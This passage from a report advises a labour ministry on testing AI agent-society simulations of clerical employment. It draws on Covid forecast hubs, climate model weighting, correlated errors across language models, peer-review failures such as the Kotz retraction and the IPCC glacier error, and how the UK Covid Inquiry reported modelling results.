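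The ministry can copy the comparison between options by running the 240 combinations again without the rule and subtracting each result from the one with the rule for the same base model, format and seed. One base model might give a fall in clerical employment of 9% with the rule and 11% without it, while another gives 1% and 3%. These results differ by 8 points between the models, but both models imply that the rule saves 2 points. The contractor would then recalculate the standard deviations using the differences. If they were 0.8 points for base models, 0.5 for formats and 0.6 for seeds, the total standard deviation would be 1.1 points and the 80% interval for the jobs saved would run from 0.6 to 3.4 points.

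This works only if the base models simulate firms responding to the rule in similar ways. If one simulates managers who review AI decisions carefully and another simulates managers who approve everything, the differences will vary as much as the totals, and the ministry will learn that its evidence for the rule depends on which company's model it bought.

Cornell could also limit the harm from a wrong decision by reversing it quickly. In the modellers' simulations, closing the campus if cases passed a set number within a few weeks limited the damage in the most pessimistic combinations. A labour ministry gets employment figures once a quarter, and clerks who lose their jobs in the meantime may not get them back. The ministry could still write a review date and a threshold into the rule, but it would need faster data from employers to react in time.

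## Comparing several simulations

The contractor's 240 runs all used the same program, in which firms cannot move offices abroad, so more runs will not show how much that omission matters. Another team given the same question might let firms relocate, or leave out conversations between clerks. Comparing several teams' answers is the most direct way to find out how much a result depends on such decisions. One team's error bars do not include this structural uncertainty.

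An ensemble can also be more accurate than its members, because averaging cancels mistakes in opposite directions. If five teams make independent errors of similar size, the error of their average is typically about 45% (1/√5) of one team's error. The benefit disappears if the teams all make the same mistake, which is more likely with agent societies than with most models.

### How a modelling hub works

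In April 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up the US Covid-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from anyone willing to follow its rules. For deaths, it worked like this:

1. The hub asked every team the same question, which was how many Covid-19 deaths each state would report in each of the coming weeks. It announced in advance that it would use Johns Hopkins University's count as the true figure.
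2. Teams submitted their answers in the same format, a set of 23 quantiles. The 10% quantile, for example, is the number that the team thinks deaths have a 10% chance of falling below.
3. Teams submitted by a weekly deadline. A team that corrected a coding error afterwards had to state publicly that it had used no newer data.
4. The hub ran a baseline model, which assumed that deaths would stay at the latest weekly figure and took its uncertainty from past changes.
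5. Once the real figures arrived, researchers scored every submission with the weighted interval score.
6. The hub combined the submissions into an ensemble, at first by averaging them and from July 2020 by taking the median at each quantile. The CDC used the result in its public communications.

The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub let teams use any method and data they liked. By May 2022 it held more than 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

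*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored 79 weeks of death forecasts, up to October 2021, from 28 models, including the hub's own baseline and ensemble. Only 17 of the other 26 had less error than the baseline, which assumed that next week would look like last week. A health department that had picked one team in 2020 could easily have picked one of the other nine.

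The ensemble had the lowest error overall, 39% below the baseline. The best single model was 37% below, but nobody could have known at the start which model that would be. The ensemble's main advantage was consistency. It was the only model to beat the baseline in every location and the only one to rank in the top half for more than three-quarters of its forecasts, although it produced the single best forecast less often than any other model. Its 95% intervals contained the real figure 90% of the time, compared with 59% for the later IHME model and less than 35% for three others.

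Accuracy fell quickly as forecasts extended further ahead. Four-week forecasts had about 76% more error than one-week forecasts, and for the two teams that forecast 20 weeks ahead in every state, the error was roughly three to four times the one-week error. Clerical employment changes more slowly than an epidemic, so these ratios do not apply to the ministry's 24-month forecast, but they are a reason to score several horizons separately.

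The ensemble performed worst during waves, when officials most needed it. Most models predicted too few deaths while a wave was rising and too many while it was falling, and combining them could not remove this shared error. During waves in North Dakota and Florida, fewer than 80% of outcomes fell inside the ensemble's 95% intervals.

### When the conditions fail

A related project, the US Covid-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, asked teams what would happen over the next three to twelve months under stated conditions. In nearly every round, the organisers chose two uncertain factors, such as vaccine uptake and how easily a new variant spread, and set a low and a high value for each. This produced four scenarios, and between four and nine teams simulated them.

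*Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) checked separately whether the scenarios' conditions came true and whether the projections were accurate when they did. The two sides in the dispute over SAGE's Omicron scenarios never agreed on a way to do this.

The hub's organisers had 28 assumptions to test across 14 published rounds, and data existed for 19 of them. For 14 of those 19, the real value lay between the low and high settings for most of the period. But in seven of the 14 rounds, a variant not included in the scenarios took over, on average 22 weeks after the projections began. The hub also scrapped one round before publication because Omicron had made it obsolete. Teams and organisers took about five weeks to publish results after agreeing the scenarios, which used up part of the time before the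 assumptions stopped holding.

For the weeks when the conditions roughly held, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained about 80% of the real figures, compared with about 40% for a typical single model. The ensemble had 39% to 58% less error than a model that assumed no change. But it identified only 24% of the periods in which cases, hospital admissions or deaths were rising. Accuracy was also sometimes a matter of luck, since in 18 of 42 comparisons the projections whose conditions came closest to reality were not the most accurate.

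Structural uncertainty was clear in one round, where the organisers gave every team the same average duration of immunity and the same minimum level of protection. The results still differed widely, partly because some models were very sensitive to exactly how immunity faded to that minimum. No single team could have discovered this by varying the two numbers it was given.

Howerton and colleagues did not test whether the hub correctly estimated the effect of a policy, which is what the ministry wants to know. The hub's record therefore supports using ensembles in general more than it supports any estimate of a rule's effect.

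### Ways to combine the results

Suppose one team's 80% interval for the change in clerical employment runs from −6% to −4%, and another's runs from −1% to 1%. Averaging the ends gives −3.5% to −1.5%, a range that both teams consider unlikely. The Scenario Modeling Hub instead pooled the probabilities, with each team's forecast contributing a share of the total. Applied to this example, that method gives an 80% interval of about −5.7% to 0.7% if both forecasts follow bell curves.

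Averaging the ends of the teams' ranges makes sense if the teams are measuring the same thing with some noise, but pooling makes sense if they disagree about how the world works, for example if only one team's simulation lets firms move abroad. The ministry should therefore pool the results and publish each team's answer beside the pooled one so that a minister can see the disagreement.

British modellers decided case by case whether to combine the results of different models. According to *Chapter 5*, they combined at least three models with equal weights to estimate how fast the virus was spreading. For complex scenarios, they looked at why the models differed instead of combining the results. Comparing models also helped to catch coding errors, since two teams are unlikely to make the same mistake.

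### The "hot model" dispute

Weighting all models equally is simple, but climate scientists have found that it can give misleading results. They rely on the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, in which research groups around the world run the same experiments on their own models. For years the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, mostly averaged the results, a practice known as model democracy.

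The project's sixth generation, CMIP6, included some models that warmed far more than the others. Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming caused by doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Evidence from temperature records, the distant past and the physics of the atmosphere suggests it is probably between 2.5°C and 4°C. *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (2022), a Carbon Brief guest post by critics of the plain average, reports that it was above 5°C in 18% of the CMIP6 models. Some of these models also reproduced past temperatures badly.

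For its sixth assessment report, in 2021, the IPCC used three studies that gave more weight to models that matched observed warming. It averaged their results with those of an emulator, a small, fast model whose settings matched the best evidence on climate sensitivity. Depending on the emissions scenario, this lowered projected warming in 2100 by 0.2°C to 0.7°C compared with the plain average. A post on RealClimate (2021), a climate science blog, said the report had "finally buried" model democracy, the practice of giving every model equal weight.

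Many researchers kept using the plain average, partly because the IPCC had published its adjusted figures only for global temperature and sea level, so someone studying local heatwaves still had to use the raw models. Climate Foresight's *The “hot model” problem* describes a study that projected a mass extinction of ocean species after 18°C of warming by 2300. In a 2022 comment in *Nature*, Zeke Hausfather and colleagues argued that such studies exaggerated the likelihood of extreme outcomes. They suggested leaving out models whose short-term response to carbon dioxide was outside the likely range. This removes about 40% of the models and roughly reproduces the IPCC's figures.

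Defenders of the full set, including Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues (2022) in *Climate impact assessments should not discount `hot' models*, replied that a model can be wrong about global temperature and still be useful for other purposes. Swaminathan, Schewe and colleagues (2024), in *Regional Impacts Poorly Constrained by Climate Sensitivity*, tested 18 models on heavy rain, drought and fire weather in regions with serious risks. In most regions, the projected change had little or no relationship with the model's sensitivity, so dropping the hot models could hide realistic dangers. However, *To What Extent Does Discounting ‘Hot’ Climate Models Improve the Predictive Skill* reports that weighting models by how well they matched past temperatures improved predictions of global average rainfall.

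The Forecast Hub's experience supports equal weights for a different reason. Its researchers found that more complicated ways of combining forecasts were slightly more accurate but less consistent. Unequal weights also have to be based on a track record, and a new simulation of AI's effects on work has none.

It is most reasonable to weight simulations equally unless independent evidence bears directly on the quantity being forecast. For example, the ministry could exclude a simulation from its employment forecast if a simple trend predicts employment more accurately. It should publish the forecast with and without that simulation, because a contractor or an official could use exclusion to remove an unwelcome result.

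Climate scientists can also keep every model and compare them at the point when each reaches a given amount of global warming, such as 2°C, whatever the year. USGS's *Approaches for Using CMIP Projections in Climate Model Ensembles* (2024) recommends this for questions in which timing does not matter. The ministry could similarly compare job losses at the point when AI does 40% of clerical work in each simulation. If the teams agree on those losses but not on the year AI reaches 40%, their dispute is over the speed of AI progress, which labour-market modelling will not settle. The ministry would still need a separate estimate of when AI will reach that level.

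### Why agent societies may agree and be wrong

If the ministry hired five teams to build agent societies, some would probably choose the same base model, and the rest would choose models trained on much of the same public text. Their simulations could therefore make the same mistakes even if the teams shared no code.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often base models make the same mistakes, using 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In a set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but the most accurate models made similar mistakes even across companies. A ministry that buys the best model from each of five companies may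 therefore get less variety than it expects.

Kim and colleagues also asked 20 models to rate how well applicants' résumés fitted various jobs, and used the ratings to simulate hiring. Each employer picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had chosen applicants independently, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. The ministry's 500 simulated firms could also tend to reject the same clerks if one base model makes all their decisions. This would exaggerate long-term unemployment unless real employers also rely on similar AI systems.

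In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions whose answers were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which Spiro compares with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. All three models overestimated how often the answer would be yes.

The figure of 0.77 probably overstates how much the models share a bias. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any bias. The three models are also several generations old, and neither study tested simulated people. The persona rewrite that Ferrara tested affected some base models far more than others, so base models do not share every fault.

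### The effective number of simulations

The effect of correlated errors is easy to calculate if every simulation has errors of the same size and every pair has the same correlation, ρ. Averaging n of them is then as good as averaging this many independent ones:

> effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Nobody seems to have measured the correlation ρ between simulations of labour markets, so 0.6 is only an illustration. At that value, five simulations would be equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6) = 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5, independent ones.

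| What the ministry combines | Effective number |
|---|---|
| 5 agent societies | 1.5 |
| 10 agent societies | 1.6 |
| 100 agent societies | 1.7 |
| 5 agent societies and 1 independent model, with equal weights | 2.0 |
| The same six, with 40% of the weight on the independent model | 2.5 |

Adding one model with unrelated errors improves a combined forecast more than adding 95 more agent societies. That model should also have more weight than any single agent society, because equal weights would give five similar simulations five times its influence on the result.

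Shared errors also make an ensemble look more certain than it is. Suppose the five results have a standard deviation of 2 points, and therefore a variance of 4. If the teams' errors have a correlation of 0.6, that 4 is only 40% of the total variance, so the total is 10 and the other 6 comes from the error that all the teams share. Averaging the five results cuts the 4 to 0.8 but does not reduce the 6, so the average's error has a standard deviation of √6.8, or 2.6 points. An analyst who assumed the errors were independent would report 2/√5, or 0.9 points.

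### Models that would add independence

| Kind of model | How it would estimate clerical employment | Main source of error | Possible overlap with an agent society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based simulation | Simulated firms follow written rules about costs and staffing | The modeller chooses the wrong rules | Both may leave out the same process, such as moving work abroad |
| Econometric model | Extends statistical relationships found in past employment data | AI changes those relationships | Both may use the same employment records |
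| Expert judgement | Labour economists and employers give probabilities separately | Experts share the fashionable view of AI | Experts and base models draw on the same public debate |

The rule-based and econometric models probably add the most, because they don't use a base model to choose what workers or firms do. Expert judgement may add less. Spiro compared base models' errors with those of people on the forecasting site Metaculus and found that, before ChatGPT existed, both tended to be too high or too low on the same subjects. The comparison covered only five subject areas, so it is weak evidence that base models inherited some human biases from their training data. The ministry should at least collect the experts' forecasts before showing them any simulation results.

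Simulations are also less independent when they share inputs. If every team copies the contractor's assumption that AI will do 55% of clerical work in 2029 and the real figure is 25%, they will all make the same error. Fixing that number for everyone makes the results easier to compare, but their spread no longer reflects uncertainty about AI itself. The Scenario Modeling Hub dealt with the same problem by giving every team both a low and a high value.

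### A hub for forecasts of AI's effects

Much of the software for a hub already exists. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* (Kerr, Borchering and colleagues, 2025) describes free tools for defining questions, checking submissions, building ensembles and scoring them. Nearly two dozen infectious disease hubs use these tools. A hub could also borrow from forecasting tournaments. FutureEval, for example, already scores professional forecasters and AI systems together. But a ministry considering a rule also needs teams to simulate the same conditions with and without that rule.

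For the ministry's question, the organisers could adopt the Scenario Modeling Hub's design:

| | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| AI does 35% of clerical work in 2029 | Scenario A | Scenario B |
| AI does 80% of clerical work in 2029 | Scenario C | Scenario D |

Each team would report the four totals, the difference between A and B, and the difference between C and D. The teams would also make unconditional forecasts for the next few quarters, which the hub could score against official statistics and a simple trend. With every submission, they would name their base model, their persona data and the source of their main assumptions, so that the organisers could group teams that were likely to share errors before setting weights.

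The main obstacle is the shortage of outcomes to score. The Forecast Hub had about 17,000 combinations of place, week and horizon to judge each model on. A country with 12 regions and quarterly employment figures produces 48 outcomes a year, and a national recession would affect all the regions at once. Several countries could build a record faster by running a joint hub and including other occupations, such as translators and call-centre staff.

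The scenarios' conditions would also go out of date after a sudden jump in what AI systems can do, as they do in pandemic modelling when an unexpected variant appears, so the organisers would need to set new ones, perhaps every quarter. That is a lot of work for one rule. A ministry acting alone could begin with three teams, each using a different kind of model, and have them run the same four scenarios by the same date without seeing one another's results.

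## Arranging independent review

If three teams give the ministry different forecasts, comparing the forecasts will not show which team made a mistake. People who did not build any of the simulations have to examine them, and the ministry has to decide who these reviewers are, what they can see and how long they have.

### What journal reviewers check

A contractor may offer a published paper as proof that its method is sound. Journal editors usually send a modelling paper for review to two to four unpaid specialists, who often spend less than a day on it. The reviewers judge whether the method suits the question and whether the conclusions follow from the results, and they may ask for extra analysis. They rarely run the code or trace numbers in the data back to their source.

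Some journals do part of the review separately. Since 2019 the American Economic Association has had a data editor whose team reruns authors' code before the association's journals publish a paper. Rerunning the code does not catch a wrong figure in the data.

Reviewers also miss mistakes in the text itself. In a 2008 study, Sara Schroter and colleagues sent about 600 reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal, papers with nine major errors deliberately inserted in each. On average the reviewers found fewer than three in the first paper, and training helped only slightly.

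### The Uzbekistan error

In April 2024 *Nature* published "The economic commitment of climate change", by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK). They used the relationship between weather and economic growth in about 1,600 regions over four decades to project future losses. They estimated that by mid-century climate change would make world income 19% lower than it would otherwise be. Retraction Watch (2025), a news site that follows withdrawn research, reports that the paper put the cost at $38 trillion a year by 2049 and was cited 168 times.

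The paper had passed peer review, but its data for Uzbekistan contained a mistake. PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) explains that the figures for 1995 to 1999 came from United Nations reports and were converted using market exchange rates instead of rates that adjust for local prices. The figures from 2000 onwards came from the national statistics agency. Output appeared to jump where the two series met, and the statistical method treated the jump as growth that the weather might help to explain.

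Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang reported the problem in a comment that *Nature* published in August 2025. They had noticed that the projected loss for 2100, 62% of world output, was about three times larger than similar earlier estimates. *Climate Change Study Predicting Dire Economic Damage Is Retracted* (Woodward and Ballard, 2025) reports that the loss fell to 23% when they removed Uzbekistan. A reviewer could have found this by rerunning the analysis with each country left out in turn, but one who only read the paper had no reason to check Uzbek exchange rates.

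A week later Christof Schötz, who also works at PIK, published a second criticism. Regions in the same country tend to prosper and struggle together, so 1,600 regions contain much less independent information than 1,600 unrelated places would. Schötz argued that the results were no longer statistically significant after a proper correction for this.

Kotz and colleagues accepted most of the criticism and revised their analysis. The two sides then quoted figures that are easy to confuse.

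| Estimate | Original paper | After a change | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss by 2100 | 62% | 23% | The critics removed Uzbekistan |
| Loss by mid-century | 19% | 17% | The original team corrected the data and added controls |
| Likely range by mid-century | 11% to 29% | 6% to 31% | The original team also allowed for links between nearby regions |

The drop from 62% to 23% makes the mistake look much more serious than the drop from 19% to 17% does, but the two drops refer to different years and different repairs. Besides correcting an exchange rate, the team reached 17% by dropping growth figures that spanned a change of data source and adding a term for long-run economic trends. No reviewer had yet approved those two choices. Schötz told Retraction Watch that the new version still ignored strong links between distant regions in the same economic zone. The team replied that the links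 weakened with distance.

*Nature* decided that the changes were too large for a correction. The team retracted the paper on 3 December 2025 and planned to submit a new version. Roger Pielke Jr., a frequent critic of how researchers present climate risks, complains in *A Huge Retraction, the Usual Playbook, and Reason for Optimism* (2025) that the journal had known of the flaws for more than 18 months.

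Some economists defend the wider finding. The EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* cites the institute's own projections, which use different data and agree with the retracted ones in sign and order of magnitude. This agreement supports the finding that the damage is serious, but it is a loose test, since both ends of the revised range would nearly pass it. The article also mentions another objection, that adding up the delayed effects of a hot year without letting them fade probably exaggerates the total.

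### What happened to documents that used the result

The paper's most important users were central banks. The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of 147 central banks and financial supervisors, publishes climate scenarios that banks use to test their exposure to losses. Its fifth set, Phase V, appeared in November 2024 and relied on the Kotz paper for its damage function. NGFS (2024) reported that projected losses of world output in 2050 rose from 2–5% in the previous set to 7–15%.

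After the criticisms appeared, the NGFS told users in a notice that the paper's authors had revised their analysis "with limited impacts on results". That was the authors' own assessment, and nobody had reviewed the revision. The NGFS added that peer review was still to come, but a busy risk manager would probably have read the notice as permission to carry on.

The NGFS responded better to the retraction. On the same day, it published a statement identifying which outputs contained the disputed losses and which did not (NGFS, 2025). Its short-term scenarios were unaffected, for example, as were its long-term estimates of damage from individual disasters, which it had carried over from the previous set. It also listed the affected variables in a footnote to a guidance document for users. It left Phase V in place, asked users to keep the retraction in mind, and announced an independent scientific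 advisory committee and a new method by the end of 2026. The NGFS publications list showed no new long-term scenarios between April and mid-October 2026.

Knowing which version each user had chosen also limited the damage. According to Forvis Mazars' *NGFS phase V climate risk scenarios*, the Bank of England, the European Central Bank and the Bank of Canada ran climate stress tests with Phase II, which was published years before the Kotz paper.

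Other users had no one to warn them. In July 2025 Britain's fiscal watchdog, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), estimated that 3°C of warming could cost the country 8% of its output by the early 2070s. Carbon Brief's *OBR* notes that this was three percentage points more than the watchdog's estimate a year earlier. The OBR's *Risks around the estimates of climate damage costs*, a box in the same report, cites the Kotz paper for the damage function. The box warns that the estimates could be too high or too low, but its online text does not mention the paper's retraction from *Nature*.

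### How the IPCC reviews its reports

The IPCC's review process is much more elaborate. Its authors send a first draft to outside experts and a second to experts and governments. Anyone who declares relevant expertise can register to comment. The authors answer every comment in writing, and the IPCC publishes the comments and answers after the report is finished. The 2021 volume on physical science received 78,007 comments. For each chapter, at least two review editors who did not write it check that the authors have dealt properly with the important comments.

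This process gives critics more power than journal review does, because they can see what happened to their objections. It still missed a well-known error in the IPCC's 2007 volume on the impacts of climate change, which stated that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at the current rate. The volume cited a 2005 report by the environmental charity WWF, which had taken the date from a 1999 magazine article about one scientist's speculation.

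The passage's numbers also could not be right. It said that the glaciers' area would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2035, although the same section gave their current area as three million hectares, or 30,000 square kilometres. The projection appears to come from a 1996 study of all the world's glaciers outside the polar regions, which gave the year as 2350.

Japan's government, one of the reviewers, had asked how certain the claim was, and another reviewer had pointed out that glaciers could not both disappear and still cover 100,000 square kilometres. The authors kept the claim, and the review editors did not stop them. In January 2010 the glaciologist Graham Cogley and colleagues traced the claim's sources in a letter to *Science*. They calculated that, for the claim to be true, the glaciers would have to melt 25 times as fast as they had in the previous four decades.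 The IPCC expressed regret that month. The claim had not appeared in the volume's summary for policymakers.

The United Nations and the IPCC then asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to examine the IPCC's procedures. Its committee reported in August 2010 that the process had worked well overall, but that the authors had not taken the reviewers' doubts about the glaciers seriously enough. Part of the problem was the volume of work, since reviewers had sent about 90,000 comments on the 2007 reports. The committee recommended that review editors pick out the most important issues and that authors answer those in full and spend less effort on minor points.

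Over the next two years the IPCC gave review editors clearer instructions and tightened its rules on sources published outside scientific journals. It also adopted a conflict-of-interest policy and a procedure for investigating possible errors after publication. The ministry can also require written answers, but they will achieve little unless someone other than the contractor decides whether each answer is good enough.

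### Who chooses the reviewers

In 2025 the US Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, chose five researchers to review the effects of greenhouse gases on the United States. All five (John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer) had argued for years that mainstream assessments overstate the danger. The Energy Department published their draft on 29 July, and the Environmental Protection Agency cited it the same day in a proposal to repeal its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which was the legal basis for limiting emissions from cars.

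More than 85 scientists, led by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, replied with over 400 pages of criticism. They accused the group of selecting convenient evidence and misrepresenting some of the studies it cited. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, funded their own study and published it in mid-September, about six weeks after announcing it. Their committee concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate and that later evidence had strengthened it.

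Wright answered that he had picked the five for their rigour and had no control over their conclusions. The department said its own staff had reviewed the draft and that it had invited public comments. Supporters of the group argued that established bodies choose like-minded authors and leave dissenters no other platform. James Comer, the Republican chair of a congressional oversight committee, made a similar complaint about the National Academies and opened an inquiry into whether their study was partisan.

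Two campaign groups sued under a 1972 law that requires federal advisory committees to represent a fair balance of views and meet in public. The department argued that the law did not cover the working group, which Wright dissolved in early September. In January 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts ruled that the department had broken the law. When the EPA completed the repeal in February, it relied mainly on legal arguments instead of the working group's science.

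The supporters have a point, because committed critics often find errors that a panel of people who already agree can miss. Christy and the others could have been useful on a panel that also included climate scientists who disagreed with them. Instead, a member of an administration that wanted the finding repealed chose all five, and a government agency used their draft before anyone outside the department could challenge it. The ministry would make the same mistake if a minister who had proposed or opposed the AI rule appointed every reviewer.

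### Review in a hurry

Report 9 reached the British government before any journal had reviewed it. Ferguson says the Imperial team, which had about 80 people by mid-March 2020, instead presented and criticised its work at regular internal meetings. Such meetings can catch many mistakes, but the reviewers were not independent because they all worked on the same project.

Cooper, Dimitriou and Arandjelovíc (2021), in *How Good is the Science That Informs Government Policy*, argue that basic faults went unchallenged as a result. The report assumed that each infected person would infect 2.4 others, an estimate based on the first 425 cases in Wuhan, even though data from Europe already existed. It tested only values from 2.0 to 2.6 and did not vary most other inputs. Cooper and colleagues also suspected that the method made the epidemic look worse than it was.

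The later study of CovidSim's uncertainty confirmed that the complaint about untested inputs was reasonable. The suspicion of exaggeration looks weaker, at least for the early weeks, because the same study found that the simulated epidemic started too slowly. British data from March 2020 showed cases doubling every three or four days, faster than Report 9 assumed. A reviewer who insisted on using that data would have made the report's message more urgent.

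Journal review usually takes months, which was far too long to wait when infections were doubling every three and a half days. But a few outsiders could have spent one day reviewing the inputs. The most useful check, whether the assumed growth rate matched the British figures, did not require access to the code.

A labour ministry can make the same comparison with rough numbers. Suppose the country has a million clerks and the rule would save 20,000 jobs over 24 months at a steady rate. Each month of delay then costs about 830 jobs, assuming that people who lose their jobs in the meantime do not get them back. Suppose also that there is a probability p that the simulation is badly wrong and the rule would destroy 10,000 jobs, and that a review would catch half of such mistakes. A review is worth the delay if:

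> p × 0.5 × 10,000 > (1 − p) × jobs lost by waiting

A two-month review would lose 1,667 jobs, so it is worthwhile only if p is above 25%. A two-week review would lose 417 jobs and is worthwhile if p is above about 8%. Few people who had read the evidence on agent societies would put the chance of a serious mistake below 8%. The ministry can also avoid most of these losses by running the review during the public consultation that a labour rule normally needs.

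Several fast review arrangements worked during the pandemic. In spring 2020 the National Academies answered questions from the White House in short letters, often within days, after other experts had checked the drafts. MIT Press started *Rapid Reviews: COVID-19*, a journal that asked specialists to review public papers that no journal had reviewed. When a widely shared paper claimed in September 2020 that a laboratory had engineered the virus, the journal published several reviews within weeks, in which reviewers found that the evidence did not support the claim.

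In 2020 Nicholas Coles, Daniël Lakens and other psychologists recruited a red team of five critics to find faults in one of their studies before they submitted it to a journal. Each critic received $200, and every serious problem they found earned a further $100 for charity. A neutral arbiter decided which problems counted. The AI Futures Project's $500 payments to its critics had a similar purpose but came only after publication.

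### A review plan for the ministry

The ministry should hold the review in two stages. Before the main runs, the panel reads the prompts, the assumption register and the pass marks for the tests, while these are still easy to change and nobody knows what result they will produce. Some journals similarly review a study's plan and agree to publish the study whatever it finds. In the second stage, the panel examines the results.

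| Panel member | Who nominates them | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| Chair, who judges the contractor's answers | The national science academy | Everything below |
| Labour economist | The national science academy | The register, the results and the employment data |
| Statistician | The national statistics office | The results of every run, including failed ones |
| Software engineer | The national science academy | The code, the settings and the logged requests and replies |
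| Specialist in testing language models, with no ties to the developer | The national science academy | The prompts and personas, and access to the base model |
| Manager who has reduced a clerical workforce | Employers' associations | A random sample of 50 simulated managers' decisions |
| Clerk or union official | Trade unions | A random sample of 50 simulated clerks' decisions |
| Appointed critic | The rule's most prominent opponents, or its supporters if the simulation counts against it | Everything above, and a budget for 20 extra runs |

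The samples must be random because a contractor who chooses them can leave out the strange ones. Twenty extra runs need about 5 million requests to the base model, a twelfth of the contractor's 240-run test. The contractor cannot nominate members but can object to one who has a conflict of interest. The ministry should pay the members because it is asking far more of them than a journal would.

Ferguson believes that scientists should advise on the likely effects of policies without campaigning for one, partly because they have no more democratic right to decide than other citizens. Other scientists think campaigning is justified when lives are at stake. Ferguson's position is safer for this panel, so members should judge whether the simulation supports the claims based on it and leave the merits of the rule to Parliament.

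The contractor should answer these questions in writing:

1. Which group of simulated firms or workers changes the result most when you remove it?
2. If the result differs greatly from earlier estimates, what causes the difference?
3. Who has read the original source of each input that the register rates red?
4. What is the smallest change to the inputs that would make the rule cost jobs instead of saving them?
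5. Which simulated decisions did the manager and the clerk on the panel find unbelievable, and how often do such decisions occur?
6. Which sentences in the draft report go beyond what the tests support?

The first question comes from the Uzbek case and the third from the glaciers. The contractor's answers go into a public log, along with any change it made and the chair's verdict. An invented entry could look like this:

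| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Comment | Without the 12 largest call-centre firms, the rule saves 0.7 percentage points of clerical employment instead of 2 |
| Contractor's first answer | Large firms matter, so the result is realistic |
| Chair's verdict | Not accepted, because the answer does not show that the data on these firms are right |
| Contractor's second answer | The staff numbers for 9 of the 12 included part-time workers twice |
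| Change | Corrected staff numbers and reran the comparison, which now gives 1.1 points |

Given the InterAcademy Council's criticism, the chair should have the contractor answer only perhaps 20 important comments in full in the log and the rest in one line each.

If members still disagree when the review ends, the ministry should publish the dissent, signed and unedited, in the same document as the panel's findings. Dissenters should state what they would change and, if they can, give their own figure. An objection such as "the saving is probably below one point, because real managers approve AI decisions without reading them" can be checked, so it is more useful to a minister than "the model is unreliable". The panel should not vote on a compromise number, because that would hide disagreement the minister needs to see.

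Finally, the ministry should keep a list of every document that uses the result, with its version number and a person to contact. The list would include the impact assessment, press releases, speeches, and publications by other bodies that ask for the data, such as a fiscal watchdog. The panel and the ministry should agree in advance what will trigger a correction.

| Event | What the ministry does |
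|---|---|
| Someone reports a plausible error that the panel has not checked | Within five working days, marks every listed document as under examination, without quoting anyone's guess about the size of the error |
| A journal corrects or retracts a source that the simulation uses | Does the same, and has the contractor rerun the comparison without that source within a month |
| The corrected saving stays above the pass mark of one percentage point | Replaces the figure in every listed document and states the old one beside it |
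| The corrected saving falls below one point, or the rule now costs jobs | Withdraws the figure, informs Parliament and asks the minister to state whether the case for the rule still holds |

The same procedure should apply after the rule has passed. A law stays in force even if its evidence is later discredited, and the officials who wrote the impact assessment may have changed jobs by then, so the ministry should make an office responsible for the list instead of a person.

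## Reporting the results to decision-makers

In November 2025 Hallett, the chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, said in *Module 2 Report* that the evidence suggested a lockdown one week before 23 March 2020 would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July by 48%, or about 23,000.

The number came from Neil Ferguson's evidence to the Inquiry and from an earlier paper by the Imperial group. *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021) fitted a model to regional data on hospital admissions, deaths and tests to estimate how fast the virus was spreading at each point, then reran the first wave with the restrictions moved a week earlier. Estimated deaths fell from 48,600 to 25,600 (95% interval 15,900 to 38,400). Even if the model's assumptions were right, the plausible saving therefore ran from about 10,000 to 33,000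 deaths.

The Inquiry published this result on a single day in wordings of very different strength. In the body of the report, it "estimated" that an earlier lockdown "could have" saved 23,000 lives. It used "modelling shows" in both the press release, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), and the short version for the public, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*. In the executive summary, it wrote that modelling "has established" the reduction in deaths. None of these three shorter documents gave a range. BBC News' *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* then left out the model and reported that the week's delay "led to 23,000 more deaths".

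### The regulator's letter

In *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, a letter of 19 February 2026, Ed Humpherson, head of the Office for Statistics Regulation, wrote that the words "established" and "would have been reduced" in the executive summary overstated how certain the result was. He also wrote that the summary risked misleading readers about what the model had compared. Ferguson had confirmed to the regulator that the model moved both the voluntary measures of 16 March and the lockdown of 23 March a week earlier, so that people start keeping their distance on 9 March and lockdown follows on 16 March. A reader of the summary would think the model had the country going straight into lockdown on 16 March, which is a different policy, and the 23,000 figure does not estimate its effect.

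Humpherson acknowledged that Knock and colleagues had not stated this explicitly in their paper and stressed that the regulator was not questioning the Inquiry's conclusions.

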